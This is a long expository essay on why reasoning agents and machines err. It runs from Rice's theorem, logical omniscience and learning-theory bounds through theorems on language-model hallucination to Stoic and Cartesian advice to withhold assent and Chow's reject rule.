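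The American logician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953. Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

The proof reduces the halting problem to each such question. If a checker could tell whether a given inspection program ever prints "cracked", it could also tell whether a program P stops on input x. We would write an inspection program that first runs P on x and then prints "cracked" regardless of the recording. This program prints "cracked" if and only if P stops on x, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same construction works for other properties with small changes.

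Rice's theorem shows that no single algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given nontrivial property. A computable system that has to answer for every program must therefore get some wrong, though it can avoid this if it may decline to answer. People can still prove things about a particular program, as CompCert's developers did. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, or whether the program stops within a thousand steps, which anyone can find out by running it.

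### Infallible and intelligent

In a lecture to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947, Turing concluded from results like these that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", as Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes* records. He was answering the objection that any machine built to decide mathematical questions must fail on some, while a mathematician can search for new methods and eventually succeed. Turing replied that a machine could be allowed to give an occasional wrong answer instead of no answer. Mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques, and we forgive them and let them try again.

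Turing's remark that an infallible machine cannot also be intelligent follows from the mathematics if intelligence includes attempting every question in an undecidable class, because a machine that always answers such questions will sometimes be wrong. But Turing also mentioned a machine that sometimes gives no answer. Such a machine could be infallible in the answers it does give, and whether it would also be intelligent depends on how many questions it could answer and how we define intelligence.

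The remark gives no reason to think that errors make a machine intelligent, or that an intelligent machine must make many of them. It also does not apply to restricted tasks. A checkers program with correct tables is infallible at checkers, and the halting argument does not rule out putting it inside a machine that makes mistakes elsewhere. The remark does not show that people can answer questions that machines can't, which Lucas and Penrose argue on other grounds.

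Turing himself emphasized learning. In the same lecture he imagined a machine that modified its instructions until they had changed "out of all recognition", like a pupil who had learnt much from his master and added more by his own work. He thought people would then have to regard the machine as showing intelligence. Its designers would not have worked out each of its procedures in advance, so they could no longer rely on their understanding of them to exclude errors.

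### Believing everything that follows

Philosophers and economists often describe an ideal reasoner who never misses a logical consequence. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka gave this idea an exact form in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). He represented an agent's beliefs by the set of possible worlds compatible with them. The agent believes a statement if it is true in all of those worlds.

Suppose the agent believes A, and B follows logically from A. Then A is true in every world in the set, and so is B, which means the agent believes B too. The agent also believes every logical truth, because these are true in all possible worlds. Logicians call this property logical omniscience. A logically omniscient agent that believed the axioms of arithmetic would also believe every theorem that follows from them, including those that mathematicians have not discovered.

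No real agent can work like this. Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every pair of statements in ordinary first-order logic, whether one follows from the other. Even simpler logics can require enormous calculations. A program can check whether a set of beliefs is consistent by trying every combination of true and false for its basic statements. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Christopher Cherniak considered a computer that checks each combination in the time light takes to cross a proton. It would need longer than the age of the universe to check 138 independent statements. Faster methods exist for many cases, but nobody knows one that is fast for all of them.

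Missing a consequence of its rules is ignorance rather than error, but a limited agent may also fail to notice a contradiction among them. If a factory's rule book contains two rules that give opposite verdicts on one rare kind of part, the inspection machine might follow both for years before such a part arrives.

A logically omniscient agent could still be badly wrong about the world if its observations were faulty, and its perfect deduction could spread the errors. If it accepted a false report, it would also accept everything that followed from that report, whereas a slower reasoner might never draw those conclusions. If it accepted two contradictory reports, it would believe every statement, since in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction.

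In 1984, the Canadian computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed separating explicit beliefs, which an agent actually holds, from implicit beliefs, which include everything that follows from them. Under this distinction, Hintikka's model describes only implicit beliefs. The distinction describes real agents more plausibly, but engineers must still decide which consequences an agent should work out in its limited time.

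### Correct by the wrong specification

A formal proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification may not express what people wanted. Suppose an engineer specifies that the inspection machine must never print "sound" for a cracked part. A program that always prints "cracked" meets this requirement, and a proof checker will accept a proof that it does. The engineer forgot to require that the machine pass sound parts.

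Chess tables have the same difficulty. Their calculations contain no error, but they use slightly different rules from the actual game. Under the fifty-move rule, either player may claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Some tables leave out this rule, so they list some positions as won even though the defender can claim a draw. Tables also leave out castling, which is nearly always impossible late in a game, so they don't contain the solution to a chess problem by Erik Pogosyants that ends with checkmate by castling.

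In formal mathematics, such differences can be harder to see. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who overlooks this when translating a conjecture into Lean may write a statement that is much easier to prove than the conjecture, or one that is false when the conjecture is true. People can reduce the risk by testing the definitions on familiar examples, or by having two teams write the statement separately and prove the versions equivalent. But no proof can show that the formal statement matches an intention that nobody has written down formally.

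The computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made this point as part of a wider attack on program verification in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, discuss it, simplify it and use the result in their own work. Proofs about programs never go through this process, because they are so long and dull that nobody reads them. They also argued that the step from informal requirements to a formal specification must be informal.

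Proof checkers answer much of the first argument, because a kernel checks the millionth step as reliably as the first. CompCert's record against Csmith also suggests that a proof few people will read can improve a program. But the argument about requirements still holds, and colleagues who discuss and reuse a specification are among those most likely to notice that it is wrong.

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that a proof can establish facts about an algorithm, which is an abstract object, but that a program running on a machine is a physical process, and whether a processor behaves as described is an empirical question that deduction cannot settle. Researchers in the field protested that he was attacking a claim they did not make. They use proofs to find out what follows from a model of the machine, much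 as engineers calculate the loads on a bridge before building it, and they know that the model needs testing.

Both sides can accept the CompCert case. The proof did not rule out the oversized numbers because the processor description was incomplete, as Fetzer's argument would lead us to expect. Improving the description allowed the proof to exclude that error for every program. After verification, the remaining doubt is about a smaller set of assumptions that people can inspect and test.

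### When people dispute the standard

People broadly agree on what would make an answer about a chess move or a crack correct, but evaluative judgments are harder. In the earlier example with one noisy reading per part, the machine made the fewest errors by printing "cracked" for any reading above 1. But a missed crack could bring down an aircraft, while scrapping a sound part only costs money. If a manager considers one missed crack as bad as ten scrapped sound parts, the best cut-off falls to about −0.15. The machine then scraps 56% of sound parts and misses 1.6% of cracked ones. At a ratio of a hundred to one, the cut-off is about −1.3, and the machine scraps 90% of sound parts and misses about 0.05% of cracked ones.

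A program can calculate these cut-offs exactly, but the calculation doesn't show which ratio is right. Some philosophers hold that no ratio is objectively right, in which case the manager's choice cannot be a cognitive error. Others hold that one ratio is better justified than another, and they need to explain why.

In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if any ideal observer would react to it with a certain kind of approval. This observer knows all non-ethical facts. Firth excluded ethical facts because the definition would be circular if the observer already knew what was right.

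The observer must also be "omnipercipient", able to imagine every relevant fact as vividly as if perceiving it. Firth added this because people can know a fact without its affecting them as it should. A manager may know that a crash would kill 200 passengers but give the number little weight, and might judge differently after picturing what each death would mean to a family. The ideal observer is also disinterested (has no stake in the matter), dispassionate, consistent and otherwise a normal human being. Firth's definition thus excludes faults in both what the observer takes in and how the observer responds.

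One objection is that two ideal observers might still disagree. Richard Brandt, an American philosopher, studied the ethics of the Hopi people of Arizona and offered some evidence for this in *Ethical Theory* (1959). The Hopi he interviewed objected less than he did to children's rough treatment of animals, and he could not trace the difference to a disagreement about facts, such as whether animals feel pain. Firth's supporters can reply that none of these people was fully informed, vividly aware of everything relevant and impartial all at once, so their disagreement doesn't prove that ideal observers would disagree. Nobody can test whether ideal observers would agree.

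Critics have also doubted that the observer is psychologically possible. Someone who vividly imagined all the suffering in the world might be too overwhelmed to judge anything, and a dispassionate observer might not react at all. Arguing against related theories of what is good for a person, Connie Rosati claimed in 1995 that some points of view exclude others. Someone who has lived through a war may no longer be able to see life as an innocent person does, so no single mind can fully appreciate both lives and compare them.

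A further objection goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks whether the gods love what is holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it. If the ideal observer approves of an act because it is right, then something else makes it right and the observer only recognizes this reliably. If the observer's approval makes the act right, we may wonder why its approval should have that authority. Firth accepted the second option, or something close to it, and relied on the observer's qualities to justify the authority.

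Firth's definition requires that any ideal observer would react in the same way. So if one fully informed and impartial observer approved of treating a missed crack as ten times as bad as a scrapped part, and another approved only of a hundred times, neither ratio would be right.

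## Learning from examples and predicting

A checkers program with a complete table never has to extend what it knows to a new case, because the table covers every position it can meet. A machine that learns from examples has to do this all the time, such as when it applies what it learned from parts that people have cut open to parts that are still whole. Its conclusion can be false even if every observation is correct and the reasoning is as good as it can be.

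### Conclusions that go beyond the evidence

Suppose a factory has cut open 10,000 parts that returned an echo where the drawing shows no hole, and all of them were cracked. An engineer concludes that the next such part will be cracked too. She could be wrong even though all 10,000 reports are true. For instance, the supplier may have just switched to an alloy with harmless grains that reflect sound.

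In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the philosopher David Hume asked what could justify a step like the engineer's. Logic alone cannot justify it, because nature could change its course without contradiction. Hume argued that experience cannot either, since every argument from experience already assumes that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones. If the engineer answers that such conclusions have usually been true, she is relying on the same kind of inference she is trying to justify.

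In one of many philosophical replies, Hans Reichenbach argued in the 1930s that if any method can find the long-run frequency of cracks, then continually updating the estimate to match the observed frequency will find it too. That is a reason to update this way, but it does not guarantee that any particular estimate is close.

The evidence also does not determine which regularity to extend, as the American philosopher Nelson Goodman emphasised in the 1950s. The 10,000 parts fit the rule "every part with such an echo is cracked", but they fit the rule "every part with such an echo is cracked if it was made before today, and uncracked otherwise" equally well. The observations do not rule out the second rule, although nobody would choose it.

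### Averaging over every possible world

A small example illustrates the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published for learning algorithms in 1996. Suppose three yes-or-no features describe each part, giving eight kinds of part, and every kind is either cracked or sound. A machine learns the true labels of five kinds and has to predict the other three. There are 2³ = 8 ways to label those three, and all eight fit the data. Whatever the machine predicts for a kind, it is right in exactly four of the eight, so averaged over all of them it is right half the time. This average is the same whether the machine follows the majority of its examples, does the opposite or tosses a coin.

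The result depends mostly on the assumption that every labelling gets equal weight in the average. Under this assumption, the label of one kind of part carries no information about the label of any other, so the examples don't help predict the labels of kinds not among them. Nearly all labellings have no pattern. With 20 features there are about a million kinds of part, and fewer than one labelling in 2⁹⁹⁹ could come from a program at least 1,000 bits shorter than a plain list of the labels.

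Cracks have causes, so there is little reason to weight all labellings equally in the factory, and the theorem does not show that learning fails there. It rules out a learner that beats all others in every possible world, and it implies that a learner's success depends on how well its built-in preferences suit the world it works in.

### Guarantees for a known list of rules

A learner can have a guarantee if somebody narrows down the possibilities in advance. Suppose an engineer writes down a million candidate rules for telling cracked parts from sound ones and knows that one of them is right about every part. The machine sees the parts one at a time, predicts a label for each and then learns the true label. The halving algorithm has two steps:

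1. The machine applies every remaining rule to the new part and predicts the label that most of them give.
2. When it learns the true label, it strikes out every rule that gave the other one.

Whenever the machine makes a mistake, at least half of the remaining rules were wrong, so at most half survive. After 19 mistakes, at most 1,000,000/2¹⁹, or about 1.9, rules can remain, so only one does. It must be the right rule, because the machine never strikes that one out, and the machine makes no more mistakes after that. The limit of 19 holds for any number of parts in any order, even if an opponent picks them to cause as many mistakes as possible.

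The guarantee can fail if the right rule is not on the list, because the machine may eventually strike out every rule. It can also fail if even one label is wrong, because that label can eliminate the right rule. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm handles both problems better because it halves a rule's vote after each error instead of striking the rule out. It makes at most about 2.41 × (m + log₂ N) mistakes, where N is the number of rules and m is the number of mistakes the best rule makes. With a million rules and a best rule that makes 10 mistakes, the limit is about 72.

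Another kind of guarantee, which dates from Leslie Valiant's 1984 work, assumes that the parts arrive at random. If a rule is wrong about more than 1% of parts, the chance that it is right about all of 2,100 randomly chosen ones is at most 0.99²¹⁰⁰, or about 7 in 10 billion. Even with a million candidate rules, the chance that any such rule fits the whole sample is below one in a thousand. The machine can therefore pick any rule that fits the sample, with 99.9% confidence that its error rate is at most 1%. A larger sample improves both figures, but in general it can't guarantee zero error or give complete certainty. The guarantee also no longer holds if the supplier changes the alloy, because the sample may not represent later parts.

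### Errors that end without notice

If the list of candidates is infinite, a learner may still stop making errors, though nobody can say in advance how many it will make. E. Mark Gold studied this case in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967). His learner sees examples from an unknown language (a set of strings) and names a candidate after each one. It identifies the language in the limit if, from some point on, it always names the right candidate.

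Suppose a factory stamps its parts with whole numbers from 1 up to some limit, and a machine has to work out the limit from the stamps it sees. The numbers come in any order, possibly with repeats, and each one turns up eventually. The machine can answer with the largest number it has seen so far. Once the highest number appears, this answer is right and stays right. But the machine cannot tell when that has happened, because the numbers it has seen never rule out a larger one.

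No machine can always succeed if the numbers may also have no limit. An opponent can show the machine the number 1 until it names 1 as the limit, which it must eventually do in case 1 is the limit. The opponent then adds 2 and waits for the machine to name 2, and so on forever. These numbers have no limit, but the machine names one infinitely many times. Gold proved that no learner can identify every language in a collection from examples alone if the collection includes all finite languages and at least one infinite one.

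Examples of strings outside the language make the task much easier. The learner can then always name the first candidate on a list that fits all the evidence. It eventually discards every wrong candidate listed before the right one, but it does not know how far down the list the right one is.

### Every computable pattern at once

In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff described a predictor whose candidates include every computer program. To predict the next digit in an endless sequence of zeros and ones, it gives each program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, discards the programs whose output contradicts the digits so far, and picks the digit with more weight behind it. If a 1,000-bit program generates the sequence, the predictor makes at most 1,000 mistakes. As in the halving algorithm, each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at 1 or less and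 can't fall below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, because the true program is never discarded.

Solomonoff also covered rows that involve chance. Let p be the true probability that the next digit is 1, let m be the probability that the predictor gives, and let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that calculates the true probabilities. The expected sum of (m − p)² over the whole endless row is at most

(ln 2 / 2) × K.

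For a K of 1,000 this comes to about 347. On average, the prediction is then off by 0.1 or more at most about 34,700 times, however long the row is. The bound limits only errors in the probabilities. If the digits come from a fair coin, half of all guesses about them will still be wrong, just as no judge can get below the Bayes error.

No machine can carry out this method, because it would have to determine which programs print the digits seen so far. Some programs run forever without printing anything, and no algorithm can always tell which ones will (the halting problem). A computer can approximate the weights by running more programs for longer, but it cannot tell how close the approximation is. The weights also depend on the programming language, since any given program is short in some language.

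The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in a 1963 paper that no computable method could do what Solomonoff's does. For any learning program that always predicts a next digit, we can write a second program that runs the learner on the digits so far and prints the opposite of its prediction. The learner then gets every digit wrong, although anyone who knew the rule that generates the digits could predict them perfectly.

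The learner in Putnam's example observes every digit without error, and a computer can produce the pattern. Its failure to predict the pattern is less worrying in practice, because the program that produces the digits has to do all of the learner's work and more. A learner could still succeed with every pattern that can be computed within a fixed time, as long as the learner itself has far more time.

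### When a probability is wrong

An agent that expects to be wrong sometimes may state a probability instead of a plain answer. A dry day does not make a forecast of a 70% chance of rain false, because the forecast left a 30% chance of no rain. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%.

Many outcomes together can give strong evidence against a forecaster. If the forecast is a 70% chance of rain on each of 1,000 independent days and it rains on 600 of them, the result is nearly seven standard deviations below the expected 700. The usual standard is calibration, which the British statistician Philip Dawid made precise in 1982. A forecaster is calibrated if, for every value of t, it rains on about a fraction t of the days when the forecast is t.

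Calibration is a weak standard by itself. If half of all parts are cracked, a machine that gives every part a 50% chance of being cracked is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify the cracked ones. A better machine is also calibrated, but gives some parts a 2% chance and others 98%.

In 1985 David Oakes showed that no deterministic forecasting method can guarantee even calibration for every possible sequence of outcomes. Dawid gave a simple counterexample in which the event happens exactly when its forecast probability is below one half. Events forecast at 30% then always happen and events forecast at 80% never do, so the forecaster is badly calibrated however it adjusts.

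The argument assumes that a forecast can affect the outcome it predicts, which is not true of rain but may be true of traffic. If a navigation company predicts a jam on a bridge, drivers may avoid the bridge and so prevent the jam.

*Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra, shows that a forecaster can stay calibrated against an opponent by choosing forecasts partly at random. The opponent may know the forecaster's method and its odds, but must fix the outcome before the draw. Suppose the possible forecasts are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the forecaster keeps a record for each. If the event has followed forecasts of 0.4 more than 40% of the time and forecasts of 0.5 less than 50% of the time, the forecaster draws between these two values. When the event happens, it adds to the surplus at 0.4 or reduces the shortage at 0.5, depending on which forecast was drawn.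 When it does not happen, the effects are reversed. With suitable odds, the effects cancel on average, apart from an error no larger than the gap between the two values.

Such a choice is always available because a forecast of 0 cannot be too high and a forecast of 1 cannot be too low. Somewhere between them there is either a value already in balance or a neighbouring pair, such as 0.4 and 0.5, where the lower value has been too low and the higher one too high. With a fine enough grid, the forecaster comes as close to calibration as desired in the long run. It needs no knowledge of the weather or the traffic to do this, so a good calibration record does not show that a forecaster understands its subject.

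### From classifying statements to producing them

During pretraining, language models learn from text by fitting a probability distribution to it. They sometimes produce plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

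Kalai and colleagues explain such errors by comparing two tasks. A model that produces statements implicitly has to tell valid ones from invalid ones, so if it cannot do the second well, it should not be able to do the first well either. To make this exact, they imagine a test in which half of the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are errors chosen at random. They turn the language model into a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They then prove that

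err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, err_iiv is the share of the test that the classifier gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model and the training distribution produce statements that the classifier accepts.

The factor of 2 arises because any error that the classifier accepts has a probability of more than 1/|E| in the model's output but only 1/(2|E|) in the test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. The classifier rejects valid statements that the model rarely produces. If such statements make up a large share of the training distribution, a calibrated model must give the same share of its output to statements that are individually rare. There are too few valid ones to fill that share, so most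 of it consists of errors.

A model that has never seen a person's birthday might give each of 365 dates the same probability. That probability, 1/365, is just below the classifier's threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half of the test wrong. In the version of the theorem that includes questions, the valid answers are the right date and "I don't know". The lower bound on the model's error rate is then 1 − 2/364, or about 99.5%, and its actual error rate is 364/365, or about 99.7%.

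The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors and that the questions resemble those in training. A model that always outputs "I don't know" or only repeats its training text never errs, but it fits the distribution of text badly. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could lower its training loss by rescaling its probabilities. Calibration here means matching the text, so a model that declined to answer more often than its training text does would be miscalibrated, even if it always estimated accurately how likely its answers were to be correct.

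### Facts that appear once

Birthdays come close to the patternless world of the no-free-lunch theorem, since knowing one person's birthday doesn't help predict another's. For facts like these, the error rate depends on how much the training text leaves out. During his wartime work, Turing devised a way to estimate how much is missing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. If 20% of the observations in a sample are of things that occur only once, the chance that the next observation will be of something new is also about 20%.

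Kalai and colleagues use this estimate to set a lower limit on errors about arbitrary facts. They assume that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of the others. Let sr be the share of N training examples that answer a question found nowhere else in the data, and let |E| be the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With a probability of at least 99%,

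err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" summarises its lower bound on errors by noting that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, one should expect a pretrained model to err on at least 20% of them. The exact bound is weaker. For a perfectly calibrated model, it is 7.7% with a million examples and 18.0% with 100 million. A matching result shows that a calibrated model's error rate need not be much higher than the share of facts seen once, so that share is close to the true minimum in this setting.

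The bound does not cover other kinds of error. Country capitals appear many times in training text, so sr is near zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, that publications are also mentioned in many places, yet models have often invented references. They suggest that a neural network may store titles less well than a database does.

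A model can also be too limited for its task. Trigram models, common in the 1980s, predicted each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of". It therefore assigns the same odds to "her mind" and "his mind" in both cases, and will be wrong half the time no matter how much training data it has.

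### Exams that reward guessing

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests hinder this. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" scores zero, then a model that is right with probability p has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) from answering. This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, and answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if the model is more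 than 75% likely to be right.

The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but the explanation of why models keep guessing also depends on the empirical assumption that developers choose and train their models to do well on such tests. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Their finding makes the assumption plausible but does not measure how much of the guessing comes from the scoring.

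### New statements and false ones

Das and Srivastava (May 2026), in *Innovation*, showed in a simplified setting without questions that giving up calibration is not enough for a model to avoid errors. They define a model's innovation rate as the share of its output that does not appear in its training data. With high probability, a model with a positive innovation rate produces falsehoods at a rate related to its innovation rate.

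Let K be the largest possible number of true statements and |U| the number of statements absent from the training data. For any d between K/|U| and 1, the theorem gives a probability of at least 1 − d that

false share ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(d|U|)).

Suppose there are at most a million true statements and a trillion unseen ones, and 30% of a model's output is new. If we set d to 0.001, the factor in brackets is 0.999. With a probability of at least 99.9%, at least 29.97% of the output is false, which means almost everything new that the model produces is false.

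Real models do far better than that, since they can add two numbers that never appeared together in their training text. The theorem rules out such successes by assuming that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. A model then has nothing to generalise from, as in the no-free-lunch theorem. Das and Srivastava also prove a version in which some unseen statements may be up to r times likelier to be true than the average one. In the example with a million truths among a trillion statements, the bound no longer constrains anything when r is a million. The result therefore applies to facts about which the training data give little guidance, such as a stranger's birthday.

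To test whether the link holds when the assumptions fail, Das and Srivastava trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews. These models predict each word from the few before it. The innovation rate closely tracked the hallucination rate, as determined by human and AI judges. But the judges only decided whether a text could be a review, not whether it was true, so this is weak evidence about factual errors. Das and Srivastava also suggest that feedback on a model's output might reduce falsehoods while still letting it produce new text.

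### Errors that become rare but never stop

Gold's learner had to name the language. In 2024, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan set an easier task, in which the learner must eventually produce only new strings that belong to the language. They proved that this is possible for every countable collection of languages (one whose members can be arranged in a list), even though the learner sees only valid examples and is never told when it errs. As with Gold's learner, the errors end after a finite but unknown time. The strings it then produces may cover only a vanishingly small fraction of the language, but a later method by Kleinberg and Fan Wei covers half, which is the most any method can guarantee.

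*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, July 2026) showed that for some collections of languages, the errors can become ever rarer but cannot end. Its example is a tree that splits in two at every level. Each branching point on level 1 holds one string, each on level 2 holds two, and so on. A language consists of all the strings along one endless path down the tree. An opponent picks a path and reveals its strings one at a time, without repeats. After each one, the learner has to produce an unrevealed string from the same path.

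When the opponent reveals a string, every other string at the same branching point must also belong to the language, so the learner can safely produce one of those. It risks an error only when none are left. Using up m branching points takes the opponent at least 1 + 2 + … + m steps. The learner therefore makes at most 140 errors in the first 10,000 steps (1.4%) and 1,413 in the first million (0.14%), and its share of errors approaches zero as the steps continue.

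The opponent can still force an error at every level. After revealing the last string at a branching point, it waits for the learner's answer and then continues along a branch that does not contain that answer. Every learner therefore makes infinitely many errors. Panigrahi and colleagues also constructed collections whose lowest achievable long-run error rate can be set to any value above zero, up to 100%.

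All these collections are uncountable. The languages that computer programs can define form a countable collection, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan's result shows that a learner can eventually stop making errors on such collections. The new theorem therefore does not limit models of ordinary text. It does show that, even with unlimited time, a learner's error rate can approach zero without its errors ever ending.

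### Are false statements inevitable?

Several researchers have concluded from theorems of this kind that language models will always hallucinate. The best-known argument, by Ziwei Xu and colleagues in 2024, uses the same method as Putnam's. Computable language models can be arranged in a list, so we can define the correct answer to the nth question to be different from the answers of the first n models. Each model is then wrong about every question from its own place in the list onwards, so the 20th model is wrong about the 20th question and all later ones.

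The argument is valid, but it relies on a truth constructed specifically to defeat the models. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) add in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that errors on infinitely many questions may still be very rare. Suppose half of all queries are question 1, a quarter are question 2, an eighth are question 3, and so on. A model that answers the first 20 questions correctly and all others incorrectly will err on fewer than one query in a million.

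Suzuki and colleagues prove that suitable training can bring the probability of a false answer as close to zero as desired, given enough good data and some knowledge of how long the questions tend to be. They compare this to Shannon's coding theorem, which also shows that the probability of error can be made arbitrarily small, but not zero. Their theorem holds even in a world without patterns, but the training data would then have to include the answers to nearly all the questions people ask, which may be far more data than anyone could collect.

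*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) accepts the mathematics on both sides but objects that the optimistic result requires the test questions to match the training data. In an open world, a model has to generalise to cases unlike those it learned from, with no guarantee that its answers are correct. This is Hume's problem of induction, and it makes errors possible without making any particular error unavoidable.

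Kalai and colleagues refute the claim that every possible model must make false statements by giving a counterexample. A system could answer some questions using a database and a calculator, and output "I don't know" for everything else. If the database is correct, the system never produces a falsehood. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also notes that models can decline to answer when they are uncertain. This leaves open how many questions a model can answer under such a policy, and whether it can recognise the ones it should decline.

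According to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), Bastounis and colleagues (2024) proved that any system that always answers and treats different wordings of a question alike will be wrong infinitely often on some classes of problems, including one within basic arithmetic. The way to avoid these errors is again to say "I don't know" to some questions, but Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that a practical mechanism, such as a threshold on the model's confidence, would identify the right ones.

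## Declining to answer and claiming less

The advice to say "I don't know" is much older than language models. Zeno, who founded the Stoic school in Athens around 300 BC, taught that a wise person avoids error by accepting only what could not be false. Statisticians and computer scientists later turned similar advice into exact rules, so we can often calculate how many questions an agent must leave unanswered to get the rest right.

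### The Stoic sage and the Academic reply

Zeno held that an impression, or how something appears to a person, becomes a belief only when the person assents to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article *Arcesilaus* explains that the Stoic sage assents only to "cognitive" impressions. Such an impression is true, comes in the right way from the object it represents, and is so detailed that no false impression could be just like it. A sage who sees her brother at arm's length in daylight may assent to the impression that he is there. If she sees only a distant figure at dusk, she withholds assent, even though "that is my brother" might be true.

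Arcesilaus, who led Plato's Academy in the third century BC, granted that people have many true impressions that come from their objects in the right way, but he argued that an impression of the same kind could always be false. Someone looking at an egg could have had the same impression from a different egg, and the same is true of twins or two marks of one seal in wax. Dreams and madness can also produce false impressions that seem just like true ones. If he was right, there are no cognitive impressions. Since the Stoics thought it irrational to assent to any other kind, their sage would have to assent to nothing.

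Arcesilaus argued that nobody should believe anything, but he took most of his premises from the Stoics. Scholars therefore dispute whether he believed this conclusion himself, which would have meant violating it, or only wanted to show that the Stoics were committed to it.

In Shannon's terms, a cognitive impression is an output that no misleading input could have produced. Whether any exist depends on which inputs we count. In the earlier example where the noise never exceeds 1.5, a reading of 3 proves that a part is cracked, so it would qualify. But that example leaves out broken cables. If a broken cable can produce any reading, a sound part could also give a 3, and no reading qualifies.

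The Stoics replied that the egg example relies on untrained observers, since some farmers on Delos could tell one egg from another. Shogry (2019), in *The Stoic Appeal to Expertise*, argues that this reply depends on the Stoic view that the mind applies concepts when it forms an impression. An expert has better concepts for eggs and can therefore have a cognitive impression where an amateur cannot. But this expertise only helps with visible differences, and although the Stoics held that no two things are exactly alike, a real difference may be too small to see. In that case the sage can avoid error by declining to say which egg it is.

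Dreams are harder to deal with, and scholars disagree about whether the Stoics thought people could recognise a cognitive impression from the inside. If people can, the Stoics have to deny that any dream is as clear as waking perception. Otherwise, some impressions may be incapable of being false, but the sage cannot tell which ones, and so cannot follow the advice to assent only to them.

### Descartes on the will and the intellect

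René Descartes gave his own version of the recipe in the Fourth Meditation of *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641). He held that the intellect only presents ideas, without affirming or denying them, and so contains no error. The will affirms or denies them, and it can do so even on questions the intellect doesn't understand, which is how error arises. Someone who affirms an unclear idea that happens to be true has also misused the will, because he reached the truth by chance. Rescher would call this a procedural error.

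Descartes thought God could have made him free of error either by giving him clear knowledge of everything he would ever have to judge, or by fixing in his memory the resolution never to judge without such knowledge. He lacked the knowledge, but thought he could fix the resolution in his memory by practice and so acquire "the habitude of not erring".

Programmers can build this division into a machine. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) defines a selective classifier as a pair of functions (f, g), where f picks a label for each case and g determines whether the machine gives that label as its answer. Baruch Spinoza objected to Descartes that people have no such separate power, because having an idea already involves affirming it. Even if Spinoza was right about people, his objection doesn't apply to a machine that can calculate a label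 without giving it as its answer.

The standard for when to give an answer is hard to justify. Descartes argued that clear and distinct perceptions must be true because they come from God, who does not deceive. His contemporary Antoine Arnauld pointed out that Descartes had relied on clear and distinct perceptions to prove that God exists.

The standard also seems to fail in practice. In the early nineteenth century, many mathematicians found it obvious that a continuous curve has a definite slope at nearly every point, and André-Marie Ampère published what he took to be a proof. In 1872 Karl Weierstrass presented a continuous curve that has no slope anywhere. Descartes could reply that the earlier mathematicians only thought they perceived the matter clearly. That reply protects his rule from counterexamples, but it also means that nobody can be sure of having followed the rule.

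### Chow's rule and the price of declining

An agent that cannot be certain can still decline to answer in the cases where it is most likely to be wrong. Chow (1957) studied this option for a machine that reads printed characters. He assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct answers, and looked for the system with the best expected result.

Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a correct answer carries none and declining carries a penalty of c. If the machine's best answer is correct with probability p, the expected penalty for giving it is 1 − p. The machine should therefore answer when p is greater than 1 − c and decline when p is smaller. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which c is 0.2, so the machine answers if p is above 80%. The machine does not need an exact value for p, since 88% and 96% lead to the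 same decision.

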